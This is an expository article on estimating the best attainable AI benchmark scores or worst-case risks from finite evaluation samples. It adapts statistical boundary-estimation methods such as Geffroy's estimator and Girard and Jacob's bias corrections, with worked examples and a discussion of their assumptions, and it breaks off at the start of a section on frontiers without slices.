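# Estimating the frontier of AI capabilities from finite evaluation samples

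## Samples, maxima and frontiers in AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and it yields a finite number of results. Many readers want to know the best score the model could reach or the worst output it could produce, and the results may include neither. Suppose testers run a language model 100 times on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and the best run scores 59%. The best possible score is at least 59%, but whether it is 60% or 75% depends on runs that nobody has made. Estimating it from the existing runs is a version of a problem that statisticians have worked on since the 1960s, which is how to find the edge of a cloud of random points when they can see only the points.

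The support of a sampling process is the set of all results it can produce. The edge, which statisticians also call the endpoint, is the highest value in the support. When the edge changes with an input, such as compute or cost, the curve it traces is the frontier. An extreme point is the highest observation in a sample, or in one slice of a sample, so the 59% run is the extreme point of the 100 runs. If testers measure every result exactly, an extreme point can equal the edge but not exceed it, and its average over many repetitions of the test is below the edge. The shortfall is the edge minus that average. Statisticians call this a negative bias because the average estimate is lower than the true value. Real scores also contain measurement noise, which is the difference between an observed score and the true expected performance it estimates. This noise can raise an observed maximum above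 the edge.

In AI, "frontier" also refers to the most capable models of the day. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the term for the available model with the highest score on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. That frontier is the best model observed so far rather than the best result attainable.

The frontier matters because a successful test establishes only a minimum for what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound and says that security measures must guard against at least those capabilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that the upper bound is the pressing question because abilities that now appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread.

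### What the sample consists of

"100 runs" can mean several things, depending on what changed from one run to the next.

When one model repeats one task with nothing changed between attempts, the results still differ because the software that generates text draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from probabilities that the model computes. These attempts are close to an ideal statistical sample because they are independent and come from the same distribution, and researchers can collect more of them with only more time and money. Researchers often summarise them with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

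Testers may instead have changed the set-up. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and compute to draw ability out of a model, and *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes it as enlarging an observed "inner hull" of ability inside an outer boundary. Set-ups make a much worse sample than attempts because testers choose them by judgement and never try most of the alternatives, so the results don't come from a fixed distribution.

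Even the size of the pool depends on which model proposes the set-ups. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated how many distinct useful prompt fragments exist for a benchmark from the overlap between repeated searches, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from recaptures. For one benchmark, the estimate was 337 when a small open model, Qwen3-8B, proposed the fragments and 1,061 when a stronger model did. Cost also limits the sample size. *Open-World Evaluations* puts the cost of Anthropic's C compiler experiment at about $20,000, and at that price a sample may well contain only one data point.

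In comparisons across models, each point is a separately trained model, with training compute as the input and performance as the output. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025), a study of neural networks that imitate the light of stars, plots the error of every training run against its compute and traces the lower envelope of the points as the "compute frontier". This curve runs through the extreme points themselves, which are the runs with the lowest error for their compute. The frontier is harder to estimate for commercial language models because the public sees only the models that companies chose to report.

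Safety testers often keep the model and its settings fixed and sample queries that might trigger a harmful behaviour. Each query receives a risk score, a continuous measure of how close the model comes to that behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the worst-query risk as the highest probability of eliciting the behaviour among n sampled queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly aims to forecast, from a sample of queries, how likely the worst query in deployment is to exceed a threshold. The same mathematics of maxima applies to estimating the greatest possible harm as to estimating the greatest possible skill.

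### When the edge is trivial

Accuracy on a benchmark has a known upper limit of 100%, and a model given unlimited attempts at each question could usually reach it. Language models convert their internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. As *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, every string of tokens therefore has a nonzero probability. That includes the right answer to any question, if it fits within the length limit.

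*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) draws the consequence: pass@k tends to 1 as k grows, for any model whose chance of success is not zero. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p of one in a million, the chance of at least one success passes 95% at about three million attempts. Similarly, the model in the opening example has some chance of scoring 100% on a whole benchmark run, although the expected wait is longer than a human lifetime. Success takes far fewer attempts on mathematics problems with few plausible numerical answers, because a weak model can guess the right number. *Beyond Pass@k* objects that a large k then confounds capability with chance.

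The strict edge also depends on how the model converts scores into probabilities. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes alternatives to the softmax that give unlikely words a probability of exactly zero. Switching to one of them changes the support, making some improbable answers impossible without changing what the model knows.

Varying the set-up does not remove the problem. Spangher and colleagues call the best score over all possible prompts "vacuously 1.0" on benchmarks with fixed answers, presumably because a prompt can contain the answers.

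So a useful target has to fix something, such as the number of draws, the budget or the methods. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, fixes the number of draws. It counts a problem as out of reach if the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 40% or less, equivalent to a success rate of about 0.2% or less per attempt, though it describes its thresholds as "not fundamental constants". Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, fix the budget and look for the best performance attainable at each level of cost from a pool of 21 language models. Spangher and colleagues fix the methods and present each ceiling as the limit of continued draws from one declared search process.

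If the set of methods is fixed, the upper limit on a model's score can be below 100%, as long as the limit applies to the expected score under each method and not to the luckiest single run. For example, a model might average at most 60% under every prompt in a stated pool, even though any one run could in principle score higher.

### Three targets

Even when the sampling process is fixed, "the best possible score" can mean at least three things: the true edge; the best of m (the expected maximum of m independent draws), which is below the edge by definition; or a high quantile, such as the score that 98% of results do not exceed.

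Suppose that each of the 100 runs used a prompt drawn at random from a large pool, that expected scores across the pool are spread evenly from 0 to 60%, and that each run measured its prompt's expected score exactly. The expected maximum of m draws is then 60% × m/(m + 1), so the highest of 100 results averages 59.4%. That figure can be too low or too high, depending on the target.

| Target | True value | Average error of the highest of 100 results |
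|---|---|---|
| True edge | 60.0% | 0.6 points too low |
| Best of 1,000 | 59.9% | 0.5 points too low |
| Best of 100 | 59.4% | none |
| 98th percentile | 58.8% | 0.6 points too high |

The errors are small here because high scores are as common as low ones, but they grow when top results are rare. Statisticians express this rarity with a tail exponent, γ. The chance that a result falls within a small distance t of the edge is about C × t^γ, where C is a constant. In the even spread γ is 1, and a larger γ means that fewer results come near the edge. Fowler and colleagues set out to correct both the underestimate from testing one model once and the overestimate from taking maxima over noisy scores.

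The right target depends on what the evaluator means by capability. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability, and criticises evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what the word means for the benchmark. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One success in a million attempts does not meet that standard, so the definition favours a quantile or an average. *Open-World Evaluations* instead targets best-case performance, meaning what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to work around incidental failures.

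The case for a quantile is stronger when planning a training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) favours a quantile of about 0.98 at each compute level, because a developer wants to know what current practice will very probably deliver, and the luckiest model ever trained is a poor guide to that. A curve through the maxima also doesn't show what share of future models should fall below it. For assessing misuse, the best of m attempts, with m set to the attacker's budget, is more suitable than a percentile, because an attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once.

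### The boundary problem in statistics

The statistical work began in 1964 with J. Geffroy's *Sur un problème d'estimation géométrique*, which estimated the upper boundary of a region from random points inside it. The method divides the region into equal slices and uses the highest point in each. *Extreme values and Haar series estimates of point process boundaries* (Girard and Jacob, 2003) gives the problem its usual form. Each point has a horizontal coordinate x between 0 and 1 and a height y between 0 and f(x), and the task is to recover the unknown function f.

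If x is the labour, energy or capital that a firm uses and y is what it produces, then f(x) is the most output attainable from that input. Economists call this the production frontier. In an early study, Deprins, Simar and Tulkens (1984) measured the efficiency of labour in post offices. Economists could also assume that the curve has a certain shape, for instance that more input never reduces the attainable output. This led to data envelopment analysis, which fits a boundary of the assumed shape around the observed firms.

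Much of the theory treats the observations as a Poisson point process, a model of randomly scattered points in which the counts in separate regions are independent and each count has a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of chance events. Girard and Jacob (2004), in *Extreme values and kernel estimates of point processes boundaries*, prefer it to a sample of fixed size because in practice the number of points is random as well as their position. The same is true of AI models, since nobody decides in advance how many will appear at a given level of compute. The Poisson model also gives a simple formula for the chance that a region is empty, which is e^(−μ) if the region contains μ points on average. A strip just below the frontier with an expected count of three is therefore empty about 5% of the time.

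No published work appears to apply these point-process estimators directly to AI scores, but related methods have been used. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) ran a data envelopment analysis on 318 language models, with price as the input and a quality score as the output. Only two models lay on the frontier, both from the vendor Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. Du altered the quality scores by 20% and found the ranking unchanged, but this check covers only the models in the data and cannot reveal a better model missing from it.

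Engineers have also estimated endpoints. A classical theorem, reviewed in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), states that if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint. *SCORE* (2026) uses the Weibull case to estimate the worst safety violation of a control system. This violation has a finite maximum because it varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of states. In AI evaluation, the endpoint is finite only in the trivial sense until evaluators choose a narrower target.

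Spangher and colleagues made the closest attempt to estimate a ceiling on AI scores, but it failed. They first tried to estimate the endpoint of their score distributions directly. They dropped this method because on every benchmark the fitted tail put the endpoint at the highest score already observed, so the estimate made no correction to the observed maximum. They then extrapolated a curve of score against the number of prompt fragments. In backtests, later results exceeded the unconstrained fitted ceiling 27% of the time, while their own standard allowed 5%. When they required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best observed score, it equalled that score on five of the six benchmarks.

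Applying the boundary theory to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, and its assumptions need testing for each kind of sample. In Girard and Jacob's basic model, the points are independent, their heights are measured without error, and their density is constant right up to the frontier. Repeated attempts can be independent, but models that share training data and architecture probably are not, and neither are prompts that testers refine from earlier ones. Constant density is the least plausible condition, because it would make results just below the frontier as common as mediocre ones.

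## Why the highest observed result falls short of the edge

AI scores are unlikely to have constant density right up to the edge, but assuming they do gives an exact formula for the shortfall, and the reasoning behind the formula carries over to harder cases. In the simplest version, which has no horizontal axis, testers draw m independent results from a uniform distribution between 0 and a, measure each one exactly and report the highest.

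The m results divide the interval from 0 to a into m + 1 pieces, with one below the lowest result, one above the highest, and the rest between neighbouring results. By symmetry, every piece has the same average length, a/(m + 1). The top piece is the gap between the observed maximum and the edge, so the average shortfall is a/(m + 1) and the expected maximum is a·m/(m + 1). With a = 0.6 and m = 100, the average shortfall is 0.6/101, or about 0.006, which is the 0.6 percentage points in the earlier example of 100 prompts.

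A calculation with probabilities gives the same answer and more detail. The maximum lies more than t below the edge only if all m results do, and each result does so with probability 1 − t/a. The chance of a gap larger than t is therefore

(1 − t/a)^m,

and integrating this from t = 0 to t = a gives a/(m + 1) again. For 100 draws between 0 and 0.6, the gap exceeds 0.018 only about 5% of the time.

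The maximum of exactly measured results can fall below the edge but never above it, so its errors don't cancel the way high and low errors partly do in an average. But the maximum's error shrinks faster as the sample grows. Ten times as many draws reduce the gap to the edge about tenfold, while reducing the typical error of an average only about threefold. In *Efficient estimation of functionals in nonparametric boundary models*, Reiß and Selk (2014) contrast the rate of 1/n for a constant edge with 1/√n for an ordinary average, where n is the number of draws.

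### Geffroy's estimator

If the edge varies with an input such as compute, testers need a maximum at each input level, but they rarely have two points at exactly the same level. Geffroy's estimator solves this by grouping nearby points into k equal slices. It draws a flat line across each slice at the height of its highest point, forming a staircase. A slice without points gets a height of zero.

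Girard and Jacob study this estimator for a Poisson point process with intensity nc, so a region of area A under the curve contains nc × A points on average. If c is 1 divided by the total area under the curve, n is the expected sample size.

Suppose the curve is flat at height a within one slice. The slice has width 1/k. The highest point lies more than t below the edge exactly when the strip of height t just under the edge is empty. That strip has area t/k, so it contains nct/k points on average, and the formula for an empty region gives

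P(gap > t) = e^(−nct/k), for t between 0 and a.

This is an exponential distribution with mean k/(nc), except that the gap cannot exceed a. Integrating the probability from 0 to a gives the exact shortfall that Girard and Jacob report:

shortfall = (k/nc) × (1 − e^(−nca/k)).

The expected number of points in the slice is nca/k. Once this number exceeds about five, the second factor is almost 1, so the shortfall is almost exactly k/(nc).

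A slice contains nc/k points per unit of height, so k/(nc) is the average vertical distance between neighboring points. The highest point falls short of the edge by about one such distance, just as it does with m draws from a fixed range. Girard and Menneteau (2011) make the connection exact in *Central limit theorems for smoothed extreme value estimates of Poisson point processes*. If a slice under a flat edge contains N points, its highest point has the same distribution as the maximum of N uniform draws, so the gap averages a/(N + 1). Averaging this over the Poisson distribution of N gives the formula above.

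Suppose nc = 12,800 and k = 128. Each slice then has 100 points per unit of height, and the shortfall is 128/12,800 = 0.01. If the edge is at 0.6, a slice contains 60 points on average and the whole sample about 7,680. The correction for empty slices is negligible, since e^(−60) is about 10^(−26).

The shortfall is much larger in small samples. If the edge is still at 0.6 but a slice contains only three points on average, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.19. This roughly describes a benchmark with three tested models in a given band of compute. The shortfall is larger still if scores near the top are rarer than mediocre ones.

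The gap also varies a lot from slice to slice, because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. In the worked case, about 37% of slices have a gap above 0.01 and about 5% have a gap above 0.03. The largest of the 128 gaps averages about 0.054, more than five times the mean gap. This agrees with Girard and Jacob's theorem that the largest gap grows like (k/nc) × ln k. The slice where a frontier looks weakest may therefore be one where the best sampled result happened to fall unusually far below the edge.

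Averaging over slices removes this variation but not the shortfall. If the edge is flat, the mean of the 128 gaps is 0.01 with a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so the average height of the staircase is almost certain to be too low by about 0.01. Girard and Jacob show that the bias grows relative to the random spread as more slices are averaged, which is why estimators that smooth the highest points also need a separate bias correction.

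The Poisson model lets the total number of points vary, whereas testers often fix it in advance, but this makes little difference. Girard and Jacob, in *A note on extreme values and kernel estimators of sample boundaries*, extend results from the Poisson case by placing a sample of n points between two Poisson samples, one slightly smaller and one slightly larger. Adding points cannot lower a maximum, so the highest points of the fixed sample lie between those of the other two. For a flat edge, the shortfall can also be calculated directly. With exactly 7,680 points spread evenly over 128 slices and an edge at 0.6, it is 0.009999 instead of 0.010000.

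### Choosing the number of slices

The shortfall given by the formula k/(nc) grows with the number of slices, k. If the edge were flat everywhere, a single slice would be best, and with nc = 12,800 the shortfall would be only 0.00008. But a single slice gives only one height, so it can't describe a curve that rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

Suppose the slope of the curve is never steeper than L in either direction. Within a slice of width 1/k, the curve can then change by at most L/k. The flat step that represents the slice cannot follow this change, so it adds an error of up to L/k. At any place on the horizontal axis, the average size of the total error is at most

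L/k + k/(nc).

Reiß and Selk derive a bound of this form in one of their proofs, for the same problem turned upside down, with points scattered above a lower boundary. The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

k = √(L × nc),

and its value there is 2√(L/(nc)).

With nc = 12,800 and L = 0.5, the best number of slices is √6,400 = 80.

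| Slices (k) | Error from a varying curve, at most L/k | Shortfall from sparse points, k/(nc) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02500 | 0.00156 | 0.02656 |
| 40 | 0.01250 | 0.00313 | 0.01563 |
| 80 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| 128 | 0.00391 | 0.01000 | 0.01391 |
| 320 | 0.00156 | 0.02500 | 0.02656 |

The bound is fairly flat near its minimum. Using half or twice the best number of slices raises it by 25%, and the estimate of L would have to be off by a factor of four to cause that. A rough idea of how fast the frontier changes is therefore enough to choose k reasonably. But having no idea of this rate is a problem, and Bouchard, Girard and colleagues, in *Some linear programming methods for frontier estimation*, describe choosing k as a practical difficulty of estimators built on slices.

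Their own method fits the smooth curve of smallest area that covers all the points. It doesn't use slices, but it still needs a window width, which has much the same role as the width of a slice. They tested the method on a jagged curve with 1,000 simulated samples for each setting. With 25 points, the average area between the estimated and true curves was lowest, at 0.111, for a window of 0.15. With 100 points, it was lowest, at 0.058, for windows of 0.07 and 0.09, and both wider and narrower windows did worse. Using four times as many points roughly halved both the best window and the error. The bound for Geffroy's estimator predicts the same pattern, although this test used a single curve and a different estimator.

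The possible error is much larger when testers don't know the shape of the curve. The bound of 0.0125 at 80 slices is 160 times the shortfall for a single slice when testers know the edge is flat. The error also falls more slowly with more data. Halving the bound for a curve with limited slope takes four times as many points and twice as many slices, while halving the shortfall for a flat edge takes only twice as many points.

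*Functional estimation and hypothesis testing in nonparametric boundary models* (Reiss and Wahl, 2017) gives a general rule for how the best estimator's error shrinks as the sample size n grows. If moving a distance d along the horizontal axis changes the curve by at most a constant times d^β, with 0 < β ≤ 1, the error falls like n^(−β/(β+1)). When the curve's slope is limited, β = 1 and the error falls like 1/√n. When the curve can rise as steeply as a square root does near zero, β = 1/2 and the error falls only like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data.

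Girard and Jacob note that this rate, which Geffroy's estimator reaches, is the minimax rate, meaning the fastest that any method can guarantee for the worst curve in the class. Other methods can still reduce the constant in front of the rate, but a faster rate requires further assumptions about the curve, for example, that it is smoother than the limit on its slope implies.

### Where the estimate can be too high

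Without measurement noise, a point at horizontal position x cannot lie above f(x), so the highest point in a slice cannot exceed the maximum of f within that slice. Girard and Menneteau therefore describe the highest point as a negatively biased estimator of that maximum.

The statement can fail for Geffroy's estimator, which extends the height of the highest point in a slice across the whole slice. If that point lies near the right-hand end and the curve is rising, the flat step can be above the curve at the left-hand end.

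If the curve rises steadily with a slope of 0.5, and nc is again 12,800, then with 80 slices it climbs by 0.00625 across each slice. The region below the curve but above its height at the slice's left-hand end is a small triangle, which contains half a point on average. This triangle is empty with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%. In the other 39% of cases, the step is higher than the true curve at the left-hand end. On average, though, the step is too low everywhere in the slice, by an amount that grows from 0.003 at the left-hand end to 0.009 at the right.

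With 20 slices, the curve climbs by 0.025 within each slice, and the triangle contains eight points on average, so it is almost never empty. On average, the step is 0.008 below the curve at the right-hand end of the slice, 0.005 above it in the middle and 0.017 above it at the left-hand end, so the staircase as a whole overestimates the area under the curve. For this curve and density, the staircase changes from an underestimate to an overestimate when the number of slices falls below about 32.

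Girard and Jacob's theorems on the spread and limiting distribution of the highest points account for this by requiring that, in each slice, the expected number of points above the curve's lowest height shrink to zero. In the example, that number is 8 with 20 slices, 0.5 with 80 and about 0.03 with 320. Only the 320-slice case has edges flat enough for k/(nc) to closely describe the shortfall everywhere in a slice.

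In an AI evaluation, the slices might be bands of training compute. Suppose an analyst takes the best score among all models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The model with that score probably used close to 10^25 operations, and a model trained with 10^24 may be unable to match it. The score can therefore overestimate the frontier at the bottom of the band, even if every test was exact. This problem does not arise when testers run one model repeatedly with one set-up, because there is no input variable to divide into slices.

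Either of two assumptions restores a guaranteed underestimate. If more input never lowers the attainable result, the highest point in a slice cannot exceed the curve at the slice's right-hand end, where compute is highest, so the analyst can assign the score to that end. If instead the slope has a known limit L, the analyst can subtract L/k from the highest point to get a step that lies on or below the curve throughout the slice. Reiß and Selk use the mirror image of this step and also give a sharper version without slices. To apply that version here, the analyst draws lines with slope L downwards on both sides of every point and takes the highest line at each position. The resulting curve cannot lie above the true frontier anywhere.

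Both guarantees depend on exact measurement, since noise can put a measured point above the true frontier at that position. The second also depends on a value of L that analysts of AI scores would have to assume. If the true frontier has a sudden jump, no finite L is large enough.

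## Smoothing the highest points and correcting their bias

Geffroy's staircase looks jagged even when the true frontier is smooth, because the gap between the highest point and the frontier varies at random from one slice to the next. Girard, Jacob and Menneteau smooth the staircase by averaging the highest points of neighbouring slices. The smoothed curve is still just as far below the frontier on average, so they also estimate this gap from the data and add it to the curve.

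### Averaging neighbouring maxima

The estimator that Girard and Jacob build from Haar series starts, as Geffroy's does, from the highest point in each of k narrow slices. The analyst groups the slices into blocks of d neighbours and estimates the frontier everywhere in a block by the plain average of its d highest points:

(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_d)/d,

where X₁ to X_d are the heights of those points. With d = 1, this is Geffroy's estimator.

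A Haar series builds a function out of steps. The coarsest step is constant over the whole axis, and every other step has one value on the left half of an interval and the opposite value on the right half. A series that stops at a given level of detail divides the axis into equal blocks, numbering 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two, and gives the function's average height over each block. The frontier's averages are unknown, so Girard and Jacob substitute the average of the highest points in each block.

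Take the flat edge at 0.6 again, with nc = 12,800 and 128 slices, and average 16 slices at a time. Each highest point has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The average of 16 also has a mean of 0.59, but its standard error, which is the typical distance from its own mean, is only 0.01/√16 = 0.0025. In general,

shortfall = k/(nc) and standard error = k/(nc√d),

so the shortfall equals √d standard errors. Neither n nor c appears in this ratio. Collecting more data shrinks both errors, but it does not bring the shortfall within the standard error.

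This invalidates the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With d = 16, the estimate averages 0.59 and the true edge is 0.01 higher, but the interval reaches only 0.0049 above the estimate. It contains the edge only if the 16 gaps average less than half their expected size, which has a probability of about 0.7%.

| Slices averaged (d) | Shortfall | Standard error | Shortfall in standard errors | 95% intervals that contain the edge |
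|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 55% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.00125 | 8 | almost none |

More averaging narrows the interval around the wrong value. Girard and Jacob prove that the average approaches a normal distribution as d grows, but that distribution is centred on the estimator's own mean rather than on the true edge. They also show that, for a flat edge, the distance between this mean and the edge, measured in standard errors, grows without limit.

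If the edge were flat across a block, a single slice as wide as the block would do better than averaging narrow slices, with a shortfall of only about 0.0006. Averaging is useful when the edge varies, because the highest point in a wide slice usually comes from where the edge is highest, while the average over narrow slices follows the edge's average height.

Each block still gets one flat value. With a slope of 0.5, the curve rises by 0.0625 across a block of 16 slices, so the flat value is wrong by about 0.031 at the block's ends, or more than 12 standard errors. Girard and Jacob's theorems therefore require enough blocks to make this error small compared with the standard error. Cutting the axis into 512 slices instead of 128, while still averaging 16 at a time, reduces the error at the ends to 0.008 and raises the standard error to 0.01. The shortfall also rises, to 0.04, so correcting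 it becomes more important.

Other versions remove the jumps between blocks. In *Projection estimates of point processes boundaries*, Girard and Jacob (2003) replace the Haar steps with smooth functions such as sines and cosines. In the kernel version, they take a weighted average of the highest points around each position, using a smooth weighting function that gives distant slices little or no weight. A position near either end of the axis has neighbours on only one side, which distorts the estimate, so they extend the data past each end with mirror images of the points. Girard and Menneteau cover all these versions with one formula that accepts general weights and allows several inputs at once, which in AI could be compute and cost. The analyst still has to choose the number of slices and the amount of smoothing, and Girard and Menneteau describe automating these choices as one of the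 main open problems. Every version is a weighted sum of the same highest points, so each one needs a correction for the shortfall.

### Adding the shortfall back

Adding k/(nc) to the estimate would correct the bias, but the analyst does not know how densely the points lie. Girard and Jacob estimate the correction from the lowest points instead. In their model, heights start at a known floor of zero, and points are as dense just above the floor as just below the frontier. The gap between the floor and the lowest point in a slice therefore averages k/(nc), the same as the gap between the frontier and the highest point. Because the floor is known, the analyst can measure the bottom gap in each slice and use the average over all k slices as the correction.

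In the example with 128 slices, the bottom gaps average 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.0009. Adding this average raises the estimate's mean from 0.59 to 0.60 and its standard error from 0.0025 to about 0.0027. Using only the 16 bottom gaps in the same block would raise the standard error to 0.0035.

Girard and Jacob prove that the corrected estimator's error, divided by its standard error, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. An ordinary 95% interval therefore contains the frontier about 95% of the time in large samples. They call the improvement in simulations "quite evident".

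If the frontier has a continuous slope, the error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. Geffroy's uncorrected estimator already reaches the 1/√n rate for curves of limited slope, so the Haar version adds a trustworthy interval but not a faster rate. For the kernel version, the correction also improves the rate that Girard and Jacob guarantee for such curves, from n^(−2/5) to n^(−4/9).

Faster rates are possible for smoother curves. If the slope changes smoothly, the best possible rate is n^(−2/3), while the sine and cosine version in Girard and Menneteau comes close to n^(−1/2). Methods that fit a polynomial within each slice can reach the best rate. Girard and Jacob prefer kernels in practice because kernels have explicit formulas, whereas polynomial fits require solving an optimisation problem and leave jumps between slices.

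The correction can also be based on N, the number of points in each slice, instead of the lowest points. Girard and Menneteau multiply the highest point in each slice by 1 + 1/N, which cancels the factor N/(N + 1) in the expected maximum of N uniform draws. With 60 points and a maximum of 0.59, the correction adds 0.0098. It also adjusts to slices with different numbers of points, which would help if some levels of compute had many more models than others.

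The kernel paper instead estimates the shortfall by dividing the sum of all the highest points by n − k. In the example, that is 75.5/7,552, or 0.01.

### The assumptions and evaluation data

All these corrections infer the spacing of points near the frontier from points elsewhere, so they depend on the density being even. Suppose each slice has 60 points and an edge at 0.6, but the density falls steadily from the floor to zero at the edge. On average, the highest point is then 0.068 below the edge, while the lowest is only 0.005 above the floor. Averaging the highest points over 16 slices and correcting the result with the lowest points still gives an estimate that is 0.063 too low, or about seven standard errors.

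The correction can also be too large. If the density rises steadily from zero at the floor to a peak at the edge, as it might on an easy benchmark where most models do well, the two gaps swap. The correction then adds 0.068 when only 0.005 is needed, and the estimate averages 0.663. Unlike an uncorrected maximum, a corrected one can exceed the true edge even when the scores have no measurement error.

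Assuming the wrong floor can also bias the estimate. Scores cannot fall below 0, but a model that guesses on four-option questions will average 0.25. If scores spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.6 and the analyst takes zero as the floor, the lowest points average about 0.256. Adding that to the highest points gives an estimate of 0.85, well above the true maximum of 0.6. Girard and Menneteau's correction also assumes a range that starts at zero, but it gives 0.604 because it multiplies the highest point by a factor close to 1.

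Using 0.25 as the floor fixes the example, but real scores can fall below the guessing rate, for instance when a model formats its answers incorrectly. Runs that crash and score exactly zero cause the opposite error. With a floor of zero, one such run in every slice makes the lowest-point correction zero.

Evaluation results are also often dependent, for instance when many models are variants of a common base model. Suppose the 60 points in a slice are 15 independent results, each appearing four times almost unchanged. The highest point then falls short by about 0.038 instead of 0.01. The lowest-point correction still works, because copying widens the gap at the bottom by the same amount. The correction by 1 + 1/N counts all 60 points as independent, so it adds only about 0.009.

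Dependence between slices is a separate problem that affects the standard error. If the highest points of any two slices in a block of 16 have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.005, twice the value for independent slices. An interval that ignores the correlation is then half as wide as it should be, even if the bias correction is perfect.

The statistical model fails when scores contain measurement noise. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the measured score of an AI model whose true expected score is 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the one-point shortfall in the example. Taking the maximum favors lucky scores, so the highest measured score may already be above the edge, and adding a correction then makes the estimate worse. Averaging over slices does not cancel this error, because the maximum in every slice favors lucky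 scores.

Even if all these conditions held, the amount of data would limit the precision of the estimate. The worked example uses about 7,680 points, but Du's analysis of price and quality covered only 318 language models. If 318 points lay evenly under a flat edge at 0.6, each of 16 slices would hold about 20 models, and the highest point in a slice would fall 0.03 below the edge on average. Averaging four slices at a time and adding the lowest-point correction would give a standard error of 0.017, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.033 on either side of the estimate.

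### When the density has a known shape

Girard and Jacob note that the uncorrected estimator still converges to the frontier under an uneven density if the density never falls below some positive level. But they add that extending the results on the estimator's distribution, which the intervals depend on, is not straightforward. Girard and Menneteau (2008), in *Smoothed extreme value estimators of non-uniform point processes boundaries*, extend these results to densities whose shape the analyst knows in advance, even if the overall number of points is unknown.

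Their method stretches or compresses the vertical scale until the points are evenly dense. If φ(x, y) is the known shape of the density at position x and height y, each height y becomes

Φ(y) = the integral of φ(x, t) from t = 0 to t = y.

On the new scale, the analyst averages the highest points and adds the usual correction, then converts the result back to the original scale.

Suppose a slice has 100 points per unit of height up to 0.5, and the density then drops almost immediately to 20 per unit, up to an edge at 0.6. The shape φ is 1 below 0.5 and 0.2 above it, so the edge is at 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52 on the new scale. On that scale, the highest points average 0.51 and the lowest average 0.01. Adding the two gives 0.52, which converts back to 0.6. The correction of 0.01 on the new scale therefore equals 0.05 on the original one.

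An analyst who wrongly assumed the density was even would skip the conversion. The highest points average about 0.555 on the original scale, and adding 0.01 gives 0.565. The lowest points are the same in both analyses, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from them.

The conversion also magnifies uncertainty. A standard error of 0.0025 on the new scale becomes 0.0125 on the original scale, because the density near the edge is only a fifth of its value lower down. Girard and Menneteau's theorem requires a positive density at the edge, so even an analyst who knows the shape exactly cannot apply it to the earlier example, in which the density falls steadily to zero.

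Girard and Menneteau developed the method for a problem in which geometry determines the shape of the density. If points are spread evenly inside a region of the plane whose whole boundary is visible from a central point, each point can be described by its angle and its distance from the centre. At each angle, the density of these distances grows in proportion to the distance, whatever the boundary looks like. They tested this case on 100 simulated samples, with n = 100, 20 slices and a curve made of sines and cosines. The area between the estimated and true curves averaged 6.2% of the area under the true curve, with a range from 3.8% to 9.6%. This is a good result for such small samples, but the simulated points followed the assumed density exactly. The experiment also did not include an uncorrected estimator, so it does not show how much of the accuracy came from the correction.

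AI scores have no geometry that fixes their density. Testers have many ordinary and poor results, but these can mislead them about the density near the top, because poor results often have causes that do not matter there, such as a broken tool or a badly formatted answer. Suppose testers add a faulty prompt template to the earlier example with an even density, and it doubles the number of results below 0.1. The average gap between results at the bottom falls from 0.01 to 0.005, so a correction based on that gap also halves. The shortfall at the top is still 0.01, because the template does not affect the best results.

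Excellent results depend on how often a strong model, a good prompt and enough compute occur together, and only results near the top provide much information about how often this happens. Without outside knowledge of the density, the analyst has to extrapolate the tail from those few results to estimate the correction.

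## How the shortfall depends on dimensions and on the rarity of top results

The worked examples so far have had one input and one score, and in most of them high scores were as common as low ones. Evaluation data often have more dimensions. For example, an analyst might want the best attainable scores on three benchmarks for a given amount of compute and money, which makes five dimensions. The best scores are also usually rare. Both differences increase the shortfall because fewer points land close to any given part of the frontier.

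### Frontiers without slices

Two estimators from economics do without Geffroy's slices by assuming something about the shape of the frontier.

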